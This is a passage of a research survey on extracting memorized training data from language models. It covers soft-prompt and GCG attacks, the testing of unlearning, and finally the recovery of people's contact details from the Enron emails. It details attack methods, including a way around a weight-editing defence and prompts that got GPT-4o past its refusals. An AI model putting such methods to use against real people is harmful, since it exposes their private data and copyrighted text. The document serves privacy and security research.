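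The excluded token may be an oddity of the training text. Tiwari and Suh give the example of a Common Crawl passage that misspells the surname of the Spanish politician Mariano Rajoy as "Rahoy". Under top-k sampling, the correct spelling had a probability of 0.97 and the misspelling had zero. The attacker learns the name but fails the exact-match test. In a phone number or an email address, one changed token would usually make the answer useless.

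A near miss on a longer passage often loses only trivial information. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* tested Llama 2 70B on passages from *The Great Gatsby* and counted continuations within five token edits of the original as matches. This made 1,606 more passages extractable, 1,289 of which had no chance of an exact match under top-k sampling. In one case, the main difference was a space after a dash. These results may not carry over to Ethicist, because GPT-Neo is far smaller and the challenge passages are of a different kind. The share of near misses among Ethicist's failures is unknown, since Zhang and colleagues report only exact matches.

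The remaining failures are probably passages for which a 50-token prefix is too weak a cue. Ethicist places the same 100 vectors before every prefix and cannot adapt them to each passage.

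## Later soft-prompt attacks: prompts computed for each prefix and combined losses

Wang and colleagues removed that limit in 2024 by training a separate transformer network, the generator, that takes a prefix as input and outputs a soft prompt for it. The attacker puts this prompt in front of the prefix and runs the target model as before. These are not per-target prompts, because the generator never receives the suffix. The attacker trains the generator once, on known prefix–suffix pairs, and then applies it to new prefixes.

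### How the generator works

The attacker can choose any prompt length. If the prompt is shorter than the prefix, the generator receives only the last tokens of the prefix. If it is longer, the attacker repeats the prefix until there are enough tokens. For the prefix "My phone number is" and a prompt of six vectors, the input would be "number is My phone number is".

When Wang and colleagues started the generator from random weights, GPT-Neo 1.3B produced none of the test suffixes. They suspected that a random generator's vectors lie far from anything the target model normally receives, so they made the generator start by outputting the target model's own token embeddings. To do this, they copied the target model's embedding layer into the generator and set the last matrix in each attention and feed-forward layer to zero. Each of these layers adds its result to its input, so a layer whose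 result is zero passes the input through unchanged. The zeroed matrices still receive gradients, so the generator can learn from there.

At the start of training, the soft prompt is roughly the prefix's own embeddings, so the attack is nearly the same as entering the prefix twice. Wang and colleagues tested the doubled prefix as a baseline, and it cut GPT-Neo 1.3B's extraction rate from 46.0% to 10.0%, perhaps because a passage that appears twice in the input makes a third copy more likely. Training the soft prompt then raised the rate to 65.1%. As in Ozdayi and colleagues' attack, the loss covers only the suffix tokens and the target model's weights stay fixed.

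### Gains on text and on code

Wang and colleagues used the extraction challenge's passages for the GPT-Neo and Pythia models, and 40,000 sequences of Java, C#, Go and SQL code for StarCoderBase. Prompts, prefixes and suffixes were each 50 tokens long.

| Model | Plain prompting | Fixed soft prompt | Generated soft prompt | Gain over fixed prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 18.9% | 23.9% | 42.1% | 18.2 |
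| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 46.0% | 53.2% | 65.1% | 11.9 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 54.0% | 64.1% | 70.2% | 6.1 |
| Pythia 410M | 23.6% | 31.8% | 51.3% | 19.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 41.6% | 49.7% | 61.7% | 12.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 51.7% | 58.5% | 66.9% | 8.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 56.1% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 5.4 |
| StarCoderBase 1B | 6.2% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 1.1 |
| StarCoderBase 3B | 7.1% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 1.3 |
| StarCoderBase 7B | 9.1% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 1.0 |

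The generated prompt performed best on all ten models. On the text models, it raised the extraction rate by 14 to 28 points over plain prompting, and the smallest models gained most. GPT-Neo 125M's rate more than doubled, rising 122.75% (112.75% in the abstract, apparently an error). On code, the gain was only about two points. The code came from a random sample, so the models had probably not memorized most of it, which would leave little for any prompt to extract.

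Oddly, on Pythia 6.9B, the generated prompt had almost the same average test loss as the fixed prompt (0.062 per token against 0.063), but its extraction rate was 5.4 points higher. A few badly predicted passages can dominate an average loss, while the extraction rate depends on whether every true token in a passage ranks first. The generator may have corrected the one or two poorly predicted tokens in some passages and worsened the predictions for passages that were already far from extractable. Wang and colleagues do not discuss this mismatch.

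### Where the extra text comes from

If a fixed prompt succeeds on unseen prefixes, that is fairly good evidence that the text came from the target model. The evidence is weaker when a generator computes a prompt for each prefix, because the generator can store much more information. A fixed prompt of 50 vectors for GPT-Neo 125M has 38,400 numbers, while one transformer layer of that model's width, at the usual proportions, has about seven million. A generator of that size could memorize many of its training passages and, when a test passage is a near copy of one of them, pass the wording to the target model through the prompt.

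In one test, Wang and colleagues gave the generator the same meaningless input for every prefix, so that its output could not depend on the passage. The extraction rate fell to about that of an ordinary fixed prompt (63.0% against 64.1% on GPT-Neo 2.7B, and 56.5% against 58.5% on Pythia 2.8B). They conclude that the gain comes from adapting the prompt to the prefix, not from the larger network as such. That seems right, but a generator that supplied the text itself would also need the prefix as input, so the test cannot rule out that explanation.

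Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that every extraction claim needs a control on text the target model never saw. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Collect passages known or suspected to be in the training data, and N similar passages known not to be.
2. Run exactly the same attack on both groups, and score each passage by how probable the attack makes it.
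3. For each suspected passage, compute p = (1 + the number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1).
4. Claim memorization only if p is at or below a false-positive rate fixed in advance.

If four of 999 controls score at least as high as the suspected passage, p is 5/1,000, which is below a 1% threshold. The guarantee holds only if the controls are comparable with the suspected passages and absent from the training data.

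Cooper and colleagues found that short suffixes are easy to guess. On Wikipedia, the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced unseen 10-token suffixes about 24% as often as ones from its training data. But for Llama 3.1 70B on books, the calibrated threshold for a 50-token suffix was a probability of only 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, so the model almost never produces an unseen 50-token passage by chance.

These thresholds apply only to the attack that produced them. An attack that trains a generator needs its own controls, because anything that makes unseen text easier to produce also raises the threshold. Good controls for the challenge data would be hard to find, since the organisers picked passages that GPT-Neo could reproduce. An easier check would be to train the same generator for GPT-2 and count how many suffixes GPT-2 then produces. Until someone runs such a check, the 65.1% is best read as an upper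 estimate of how much the generator extracted from GPT-Neo's weights. The jump on the 125M model is the most doubtful result, because the organisers never required a model that small to have memorised the passages.

### CoSPED's losses

CoSPED went back to one fixed prompt of 100 vectors and changed the training loss and the decoding. Yang and colleagues, at the Singapore company ST Engineering, released it in October 2025 and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2026. No newer soft-prompt extraction attack appears to have been published by December 2026.

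Yang and colleagues start from one of two base losses. The first is the ordinary loss. The second is focal loss, which multiplies each token's loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the true token, and by a constant. A token at 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss and a token at 0.5 keeps 25%, so training concentrates on the tokens the model finds hard. To either base they add terms for particular groups of tokens:

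- The **smoothing loss** is Ethicist's term for the five worst tokens.
- The **dynamic loss** replaces the fixed five with a number that grows when the model is doing badly.
- The **additive loss** gives extra weight to tokens that the model often got wrong in training.
- The **common loss** gives extra weight to the most frequently used tenth of the vocabulary, after Yang and colleagues noticed that the error-prone tokens were mostly common ones.

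With the published settings, the dynamic loss hardly differs from smoothing. It covers

k = 5 + 5 · (L − 0.1)

tokens once the average loss L exceeds 0.1, and five tokens otherwise. Wang and colleagues measured an average loss of 0.202 for GPT-Neo 1.3B on these passages without a prompt, and 0.133 with a fixed one. That makes k about 5.5 at the start of training and 5.2 at the end. Only a batch much harder than average would bring in even one more token.

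Yang and colleagues trained prompts with 16 combinations and averaged five runs of each. They paired each of the two bases with either smoothing or dynamic loss, with and without each of the additive and common terms. Each change can therefore be judged from eight comparisons in which nothing else differs.

| Change | Average effect on exact extraction rate (points) | Comparisons in which the rate rose |
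|---|---|---|
| Adding the additive loss | +1.3 | 8 of 8 |
| Adding the common loss | −0.4 | 3 of 8 |
| Dynamic loss in place of smoothing | −0.5 | 2 of 8 |
| Focal loss in place of the ordinary loss | −0.2 | 3 of 8 |

Only the additive loss clearly helps. The best combination used focal, smoothing and additive loss, leaving out two of the three new losses. It scored 64.9%, compared with 61.2% for ordinary loss alone. The paper describes a training set and a test set but no third set for choosing among the 16 combinations. If Yang and colleagues picked the winner by its test score, part of its lead is due to chance.

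### Self-consistency decoding

The attacker generates several candidate suffixes with a conventional decoding rule and splits them into groups of three. From each group, the attacker keeps the candidate whose ratio of distinct tokens to total tokens is closest to 0.7. For a 50-token suffix, the target is 35 distinct tokens, so among candidates with 31, 36 and 44, the attacker keeps the one with 36.

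The name comes from a technique for reasoning problems that picks the most common answer among the samples, but CoSPED's rule neither compares the candidates with one another nor uses the model's probabilities. It would choose a wrong suffix with a more typical vocabulary over a true one that repeats itself, as code and legal notices do.

Even so, with a prompt trained on the ordinary loss, the rule reached 64.2%, close to beam search (64.5%) and above top-p sampling (62.3%). This is probably because the candidates were mostly identical, so the choice among them seldom mattered. The rule's advantage over beam search is speed: it takes 13.4 milliseconds per suffix, compared with 18.7. But it provides no confidence score, and Yang and colleagues do not report a score at 100 errors, so it is unclear whether CoSPED's extra suffixes would be easy to tell from its mistakes.

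### How much progress 65.2% represents

On GPT-Neo 1.3B, Yang and colleagues report 65.2% for CoSPED, 62.3% for Ethicist and 54.3% for Ozdayi and colleagues' prompt. Most of CoSPED's lead depends on the decoding method used for the older attacks. The 54.3% comes from greedy decoding, but Ozdayi and colleagues had reached 61.4% with a longer prompt and 20 beams. The Ethicist figure comes from sampling, but Zhang and colleagues had already reported 64.5% with beam search in 2023.

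The remaining difference is 0.7 points, or seven passages in a test set of 1,000. At a success rate near 65%, the choice of passages shifts a result by about 1.5 points in either direction, and shifts the difference between two attacks tested on different passages by about two points. The ±0.2 that Yang and colleagues report with their result covers only the variation between runs. Their figures for CoSPED at the same prompt and prefix lengths range from 63.9% to 65.2% across tables, and the result for Ethicist with beam search falls within that range.

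CoSPED probably beats Ethicist with sampling, since it leads in all the paper's comparisons on the unedited model. The lead is about three points with 100 vectors and a 50-token prefix, but shrinks to less than one point in some of the tests with longer prefixes. There is no good evidence that CoSPED beats Ethicist with beam search or Wang and colleagues' generator, which reached 65.1%, a result the paper does not mention. Three quite different attacks have now reached 64% to 65% on this model, and none has clearly exceeded that.

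### The Pythia result

On Pythia 1.4B, CoSPED recovered 51.7% of the suffixes. Yang and colleagues conclude that Pythia resists extraction better than GPT-Neo and attribute this to its architecture. Pythia encodes a token's position by rotating its internal vectors, runs its attention and feed-forward steps in parallel, and attends to the whole context in every layer, whereas some of GPT-Neo's layers see only nearby tokens. Yang and colleagues also cite the width of Pythia's feed-forward layers (8,192), but GPT-Neo 1.3B's are equally wide.

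Part of any gap between GPT-Neo and Pythia must come from the benchmark, because the organisers kept only passages that a GPT-Neo model could complete from some prefix and nobody applied that filter to Pythia. CoSPED's results with 150-token prefixes, 95.1% on GPT-Neo and 65.0% on Pythia, fit this explanation. Selection alone does not explain the size of that gap, though, because other attacks on the challenge's passages had much closer results on the two models.

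| Attack | GPT-Neo 1.3B | Pythia 1.4B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting (Wang and colleagues) | 46.0% | 41.6% | 4.4 |
| 20 samples ranked by likelihood (Al Sahili and colleagues) | 50.8% | 48.9% | 1.9 |
| Fixed soft prompt (Wang and colleagues) | 53.2% | 49.7% | 3.5 |
| Generated soft prompt (Wang and colleagues) | 65.1% | 61.7% | 3.4 |
| CoSPED (Yang and colleagues) | 64.5% | 51.7% | 12.8 |

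Wang and colleagues' prompts helped both models about equally, which is evidence against the idea that Pythia's architecture makes soft prompts less effective. Their 61.7% extraction rate on Pythia also means that the model had memorized at least ten percentage points more than CoSPED recovered, unless the generator supplied the difference. Al Sahili and colleagues' attack extracted 70.6% of the suffixes from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that shares Pythia's rotary position embeddings and parallel attention and feed-forward layers, but only 62.5% from the slightly larger Pythia 6.9B.

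The trouble probably comes from how Yang and colleagues prepared the data. The challenge's passages are stored as GPT-2 tokens, which GPT-Neo and GPT-J also use but Pythia does not. They added padding to align the inputs, and padding in the wrong place could spoil the prefix or the comparison with the true suffix. Running plain prompting on Pythia with the same data would have exposed such a problem, but they did not do this.

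### Moving a prompt to another model

Yang and colleagues also tried to reuse a prompt trained on GPT-Neo 1.3B against GPT-Neo 2.7B, whose embedding vectors are longer. They either replaced each trained vector with the nearest real token or stretched the vectors to the new size with a linear layer. Both methods lowered the larger model's rate, from 59.0% with no prompt to 38.4% with the nearest tokens and 35.4% with the stretched vectors.

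The nearest tokens were numbers 0 to 99 of the vocabulary, in order. That pattern would arise if the vectors started as the embeddings of those tokens, a common default in prompt-tuning code, and training moved them only slightly. The paper, however, describes the start as random. Wang and colleagues had tried almost the same text, the first 50 tokens of the vocabulary, as a baseline and found that it lowered extraction on every model. The soft prompt's effect evidently comes entirely from the small shifts made in training, and rounding the vectors to real words destroys it. An attacker who can only type text therefore can't use a soft prompt trained on an open model, at least not by converting it to the nearest tokens.

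### A defence that edits the weights

CoSPED's defence edits the model itself, using an adapted form of Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a technique for changing single facts in a model. ROME adds a simple correction to one weight matrix so that a chosen input produces a different output while outputs for other inputs change little. Because ROME was built for one-token answers, Yang and colleagues applied it to the first token of the suffix. If the training text continues "Living without an aim is like" with "sailing without a compass", the edit makes "sailing" unlikely. One wrong token fails the exact-match test and usually changes the rest of the continuation.

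The edit stopped extraction almost completely. CoSPED recovered the first five suffix tokens for 1.6% of prefixes, down from 85.2%, and all 50 tokens for none, down from 63.9%. Ethicist's results fell similarly. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the edited model's accuracy fell from 27.7% to 26.0%, and its perplexity rose by 2%. Editing for about three times as long more than doubled the perplexity, so Yang and colleagues chose the lighter edit.

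The paper does not report retraining the soft prompts on the edited model. If they were not retrained, the test shows only that an old prompt stops working once the weights change. The threat model gives the attacker full access to the weights, so the attacker can train a new prompt, which took Ozdayi and colleagues under an hour. Ethicist's smoothing loss might suit this retraining well, because it counts the five suffix tokens with the highest loss eight times as much as the others, and after the edit the first token would usually be among those five.

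An attacker could get around the edit even without retraining. For each prefix, they would take the 100 most probable first tokens, let the model continue from each one, and keep the continuation whose remaining 49 tokens are most probable. This takes no more computation than the 100 samples Ethicist already draws. It would fail only if the edit had pushed the true token out of the top 100 or had damaged the model's memory of what follows. It is unclear from Yang and colleagues' results whether either happened, because every extraction rate they report counts a suffix as not extracted when its first token is wrong.

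## Prompts optimized to produce one particular string

CoSPED, Ethicist and the other soft-prompt attacks train a prompt on known passages and then test it on passages left out of that training, so the text they recover probably came from the model rather than the prompt. Per-target optimization doesn't provide this evidence, because the attacker already has the complete string and adjusts a prompt until the model outputs it.

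In the phone-number example, the attacker would write out "My phone number is 555-0142" and optimize a prompt until the model produced the whole sentence. The attacker must already know the number, so the method is useful mainly for auditing, such as when an author wants to show that a model has stored a passage from a book. But the model may produce the number because it memorized it or because the optimized prompt encodes it. If the same procedure works just as well for 555-0143, a number that appears nowhere in the training data, its success with 555-0142 is not evidence of memorization.

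### How much a prompt can hold

GPT-Neo has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each token carries at most log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits, and a 50-token suffix needs at most about 781 bits. One soft-prompt vector for GPT-Neo 1.3B has 2,048 numbers. If each number is stored in 16 bits, the vector holds 32,768 bits, enough for about 42 such suffixes.

This space matters only if a frozen model can recover the text stored in it. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They trained a separate vector for each text and looked for the longest texts on which the model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly.

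| Text | Longest text, Pythia 1.4B (tokens) | Longest text, Llama 3.1 8B (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Old books, which Pythia's training data included | 160 | 1,568 |
| Fan fiction published after October 2024 | 192 | 1,568 |
| Random words | 139 | 792 |

The models did no better on books from the training data than on stories they had never seen. For natural text, a single vector supplied Pythia 1.4B with nearly 800 bits of information, only 2.4% of the theoretical capacity but about as much as the most unpredictable 50-token suffix would need.

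These lengths are somewhat overstated, because Kuratov and colleagues gave the model the correct earlier tokens at every step. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that vectors with 99.1% accuracy on this measure failed almost completely when Llama 3.1 8B had to continue from its own output, because the errors fell on the first two tokens. They lengthened the target one token at a time and required perfect reproduction at each stage. With this method, one vector made Pythia 1.4B write an average of 430 tokens exactly under greedy decoding. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) used strings of random characters as targets, which are almost certainly absent from any training set. One vector produced 150 characters, and ten vectors produced more than 400.

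Exact reproduction from an optimized vector is not evidence of memorization, because the vector itself can encode the text. A typed prompt can also contain the text it is meant to extract. When Cooper and colleagues told OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat 3,000 training passages and 3,000 unseen ones, it succeeded equally often on both.

A more useful measure is how much information the prompt has to supply. If the model already gives a string probability p, the prompt must supply about −log₂ p bits to make it certain. GPT-Neo 1.3B has a perplexity of 9.2 on unseen text from The Pile, so an ordinary 50-token passage needs about 50 × log₂ 9.2, or 160 bits. On the extraction challenge's passages, the model's average loss after the true prefix is 0.202 per token, so the whole 50-token suffix needs only about 15 bits, roughly the capacity of one typed token. If a string needs far fewer bits than similar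 text the model has never seen, the model has probably memorized it.

### The adversarial compression ratio

In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) turned a version of this idea into a test. They count tokens instead of bits, because they want a measure that non-technical readers, including courts, can follow:

compression ratio = (tokens in the string) / (tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it)

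Schwarzschild and colleagues call a string from the training data memorized if it has more tokens than the shortest prompt that makes the model output it exactly under greedy decoding. The ratio of the two lengths is then above one. For example, a 20-token sentence whose shortest such prompt has 5 tokens has a ratio of 4. An instruction to repeat the sentence has to contain the sentence, so it is longer than its output and cannot pass the test.

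There are more than 10²³ possible prompts of just five tokens, so nobody can try them all. Schwarzschild and colleagues search with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method that one of them, Zico Kolter, had helped to develop in 2023 to break the safety training of chat models. A soft prompt can move by tiny amounts, but a typed prompt can change only by swapping one token for another. GCG works as follows:

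1. Start with a prompt of random tokens and compute the loss on the target string.
2. Use the gradient to estimate, for each position in the prompt, which replacement tokens would lower the loss most.
3. Build a batch of new prompts, each with one randomly chosen swap from those lists, and run the model on all of them. The gradient is only a rough guide to the effect of a whole swap, so this step measures the real effect.
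4. Keep the prompt with the lowest loss and repeat.

An outer loop called MiniPrompt varies the length of the prompt. It starts with five tokens, adds five after a failure and removes one after a success. For a 20-token target, the search might fail with five tokens, succeed with ten and nine, then fail with eight and stop. The ratio is then 20/9, or about 2.2. For models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, the search takes a few minutes on a single workstation graphics card if the string is easily compressed, and up to about ten hours in the worst case.

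The main results are for Pythia 1.4B.

| Text | Average ratio | Share with a ratio above one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 famous quotations | 1.17 | 47% |
| ChatGPT paraphrases of the same quotations | 0.68 | 11% |
| Wikipedia sentences from The Pile | between the quotations and the news | some |
| Associated Press sentences from November 2023 | at most 1 | 0% |
| 100 strings of 3 to 17 random tokens | at most 1 | 0% |

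The compressible Wikipedia sentences were mostly stock phrases that appear many times online, such as a description of a historic apartment building in Indianapolis. Larger Pythia models could compress more of the quotations, which is consistent with earlier findings that larger models memorize more.

### What a ratio above one proves

Schwarzschild and colleagues present the random strings as a check against false positives, but this check was almost certain to pass. Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces only one output, and there are about 50,000 times as many strings of a given length as there are shorter prompts. So at most about one random string in 50,000 can have a ratio above one, however good the search is.

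The news sentences are a better check because ordinary English is much more predictable than random tokens. At the perplexity used above, a 50-token passage takes about 160 bits to encode, which ten or eleven typed tokens could hold. An ideal prompt might therefore reach a ratio near 5 on text the model has never seen. MiniPrompt's ratio never exceeded one on the news sentences, either because the model cannot use short prompts this efficiently or because the search did not find the best ones.

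MiniPrompt gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest prompt, as Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge. The true ratio may therefore be higher than the reported one, so the test can miss memorized strings. The search also stops at the first failure after a success, so an unlucky run can end it early. A better search would raise the ratios of unseen text too, and the result for news might then no longer be zero.

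Replacing GCG with a random search that uses no gradients tested whether GCG's gradients favour some kinds of text. The random search did slightly worse but showed the same pattern across the four main kinds of text, so a bias in the gradients is unlikely. A much stronger search could still find a different pattern, since random search is weaker than GCG.

The paraphrased quotations show why the threshold matters. Schwarzschild and colleagues take the drop from 47% for the original quotations to 11% for the paraphrases as a sign that the test detects exact wording, which seems right. But 11% still passed, even though ChatGPT had just written the paraphrases and most were probably not in The Pile. Some may have passed because they were close enough to the original for the model's memory of it to help. The others would be false positives.

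In 2026, Cooper and colleagues repeated the search on Llama 2 13B with the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take, and it succeeded. It also succeeded on a sentence of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. They conclude that passing the test does not show that the model memorized Gretzky's line, though it may have.

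The unseen controls that Cooper and colleagues call for would fix this, but a 1% false-positive rate requires at least 99 of them. At up to ten hours each, the searches could occupy one graphics card for 41 days. Schwarzschild and colleagues considered a less compute-intensive test, which requires a higher ratio than an ordinary text compressor achieves on the same string. Far fewer of their samples passed that threshold.

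Even a very short prompt can contain part of the string it is optimized to produce. In one example, two optimized tokens after a fixed request for a famous quote made Llama 2 produce the line that begins "Imperfection is beauty". One of the two tokens was "imper", so the prompt supplied the start of the quotation, though the model had almost certainly memorized the rest.

### Models trained to forget

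Many researchers use optimized prompts to test unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer reveals chosen information. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps of unlearning, the model could not complete any of the forgotten answers exactly, but short optimized prompts still made it produce a considerable share of them.

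In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) attacked unlearned models by placing trained vectors after each question. They optimized the vectors to produce an opening that doesn't reveal the answer, such as "Sure, the answer is", and the model then had to continue on its own. Leaving the answer out of the optimization target removes the most obvious way for it to get into the prompt.

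Their first target was a version of Llama 2 that Microsoft researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 questions with GPT-4's help and counted a question as solved if any of the model's responses contained the right keyword.

| Model and attack | Questions solved |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 2, asked once | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, asked once | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples per question | 27.8% |
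| Unlearned model, vectors trained for each question, final layer only | up to 20.0% |
| Unlearned model, vectors trained on all questions together, final layer only | up to 25.5% |
| The same vectors, also reading the model's intermediate layers | up to 30.9% |
| Trained vectors combined with random sampling | 38.2% |

One shared set of vectors did better than a separate set for each question, and one to five vectors did better than twenty. A larger or more specialised prompt fitted the opening phrase more closely, which evidently did not help the model answer. Schwinn and colleagues also trained the vectors on a quarter of the questions and solved 28.6% of the others with them. The vectors could not have held the answers to questions they were not trained on, so this result is the paper's best evidence that the weights still held some knowledge of Harry Potter.

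The figures still overstate how much knowledge was left. The attacked model had many attempts at each question and the original model had one, so the 38.2% does not mean that the attack restored more knowledge than the original model had. Repeated sampling without optimization solved more questions than ten of the twelve versions of the trained-vector attack. A keyword can also appear by chance in 100 answers, and asking the same questions of a model that was not trained on Harry Potter would measure how often that happens.

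Their TOFU results are weaker evidence. They score answers with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, and the attacks raised the score from at most 0.28 to between 0.49 and 0.54. But a wrong answer can score just as well. In TOFU, the father of the invented author Hina Ameen is a real estate agent and her mother is a doctor. In the experiment on Phi-1.5, the unlearned model replied that her father was an environmental scientist and her mother an architect. Both jobs are wrong, but the reply contains eight of the fourteen words in the correct answer, so it scores about 0.57.

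Chen and colleagues ran the missing control for attacks that optimize toward the answer by including a model never trained on the data. They counted how many trained vectors it took to make a model give the exact TOFU answer. Llama 2 needed an average of 3.07 vectors if it had never been trained on TOFU, 2.95 if it had, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after each of seven unlearning methods. None of the differences was statistically significant. An auditor using such an attack could not distinguish a model that had unlearned TOFU from one that had never been trained on it. This rules out such attacks as a test of unlearning. It does not refute Schwinn and colleagues' result on unseen questions, because their target did not contain the answers.

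Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) extend the doubt to typed prompts in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. Earlier researchers had optimized a 100-token prefix on fewer than ten questions, and it raised an unlearned model's score to nearly 55% on a biology test of about 1,300 four-choice questions. Feng and colleagues estimate that the model's correct answers amount to about 1,430 bits and that 100 tokens can hold about 1,500, so the prefix could encode those answers.

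Although the optimization used few of the questions, it could still put answers to the others into the prefix, because it also pulls the unlearned model's internal activations toward those of the original model, which knows the answers. Feng and colleagues tested this idea by overfitting a copy of Llama 3.2 1B to the test questions, optimizing a prefix on that copy with seven of them, and giving the prefix to the ordinary model. The ordinary model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have carried answers across, or it may just have made the model better at multiple-choice questions. Testing a prefix optimized on a copy that was not trained on the test questions would help distinguish these explanations.

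Other work avoids the problem by using prompts that cannot contain the answers. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports that adding filler text in Hindi raised the score of a model unlearned with ELM to 57.3% on the same kind of biology questions, compared with 66.5% for the original model. The filler has no information about biology, so most of the knowledge must have stayed in the model. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) also recovered forgotten facts without supplying new knowledge, and under most methods questions that needed several steps of reasoning worked better than direct ones.

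*Nullify* (2026) uses the strongest control, a model retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. Across six kinds of adversarial prompt, the original model's outputs contained the answer to be forgotten 39.1% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the retrained model. With fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice prompts, the rates were 28.5% for the original and 21.0% for the retrained model, so about three quarters of the apparent leakage in that format occurs even without training on the data. Only leakage above the retrained model's rate is evidence that an unlearned model has retained the data.

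A successful attack does not always reveal retained knowledge, because the prompt itself can state the answer. Some recent work still assumes otherwise. *REBEL* (2026), in which one model evolves prompts against another without using gradients, assumes that no prompt should reliably elicit information that unlearning has truly removed. This is reasonable if the search cannot see the answer and the same search fails on a model that never learned it. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) gives some support to the broader idea that attacks reveal retained knowledge. It measures how much of the forgotten information remains in a model's internal representations and finds that attacks succeed more often on models where more remains. This suggests that, across many models, attack success partly reflects how much information remains, but it doesn't show which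 of an attack's successes come from that information.

### Prompts written by another model

An attacker without access to the target model's gradients can have a second language model write and improve the prompts. In *Alpaca against Vicuna*, Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2024) used Zephyr, an open 7-billion-parameter chat model, for this. The targets were chat models built on Llama, Falcon and OLMo, whose developers had disclosed their training data. Kassem and colleagues split training passages of 200, 300 and 500 tokens into a prefix (the first third) and a suffix (the rest).

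1. GPT-4 reads the whole passage, including the suffix, and turns it into an instruction.
2. Zephyr writes 24 paraphrases of the instruction, and the target model answers each one.
3. Each paraphrase earns points for the overlap between the answer and the true suffix and loses points for the overlap between the paraphrase itself and the suffix.
4. The highest-scoring paraphrase becomes the starting point for the next round. After three rounds, the attacker keeps the best prompt found.

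The penalty in step 3 is meant to stop the attacker from pasting the suffix into the prompt. ROUGE-L measures both overlaps by finding the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The scores in the table are averages of the published scores over five kinds of text: code, scientific papers, books and two collections of web pages.

| Target model | Answer's overlap with the suffix, true prefix as prompt | Answer's overlap with the suffix, optimized prompt | True prefix's own overlap with the suffix | Optimized prompt's own overlap with the suffix |
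|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.176 | 0.238 | 0.109 | 0.095 |
| Vicuna | 0.216 | 0.239 | 0.112 | 0.091 |
| Tulu | 0.192 | 0.252 | 0.110 | 0.093 |

According to the abstract, overlap with training data was 23.7% higher than the baseline, which is a gain of about five percentage points. GCG, which needs the model's weights, gained only about one point over the true prefix. Both results are much weaker than exact extraction. An answer with a ROUGE-L score of 0.25 shares about a quarter of its words, in order, with the true suffix, and many of those could be common words.

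The optimized prompts share slightly less wording with the suffix than the true prefixes do, so they aren't copying it, but they may still describe it. GPT-4 is given the suffix when it writes the first instruction, and a request for a scene in which certain characters do certain things can reveal the plot in different words. ROUGE-L does not detect that. Kassem and colleagues therefore also built prompts from the prefix alone. The scores were similar, which is good evidence that the results did not depend mainly on describing the suffix.

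The attack also benefits from selection, because it keeps whichever of up to 72 prompts scores best against the true suffix, while the baseline gets one attempt. Even if every prompt were equally good, the highest of 72 scores would usually beat a single one. Giving the baseline 72 random samples and keeping the best would show how much of the five points comes from selection.

Kassem and colleagues also compared books from the training data with books outside it. The attack scored 23.3 out of 100 on training books and 16.7 on the others, so more than two thirds of the overlap on training books could have arisen without memorization. The remaining 6.6 points are a reasonable estimate of memorization's contribution, provided that the two groups of books are similar in style and difficulty. In their test on the unlearned Harry Potter model, optimized prompts reached an overlap of 23.6%, compared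 with 10.2% for the true prefixes, but some of that gain would probably also appear on a novel outside the model's training data.

Because the method needs only the target model's answers, it also works on commercial models. GPT-4o's outputs overlapped by about 25% with excerpts from books and *New York Times* articles, roughly twice the overlap Kassem and colleagues got by simply asking it to continue the text. GPT-4o refused 26% of plain requests to continue Harry Potter passages but none of the optimized prompts.

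A real attacker does not have the suffix, so they cannot score answers against it. For this case, Kassem and colleagues trained a classifier on prompts they had already scored against known suffixes. It predicts from the prompt alone whether the model will output memorized text. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 70%. They describe it as a step toward a practical attack.

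## Asking a pretrained model for a named person's contact details

The attacks on the challenge passages start from a piece of the training text, but an attacker who wants one person's phone number usually has no such piece. They have a name, perhaps with an employer or a postal address, and must write their own prompt, such as "The phone number of Jane Doe is". Those words may never have appeared in the training text, so the model can answer only if it has linked the number to the name. Completing a passage doesn't require that link, because a model can continue the opening of an email with the correct signature block by repeating a memorized sequence of tokens.

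Personally identifiable information, or PII, includes names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details. Most of the studies below use the Enron emails, more than 600,000 messages from 158 employees of an American energy company. GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia were trained on the Pile, which includes these emails, so anyone can check whether an address was in their training data.

### Recall from the context and recall from the name

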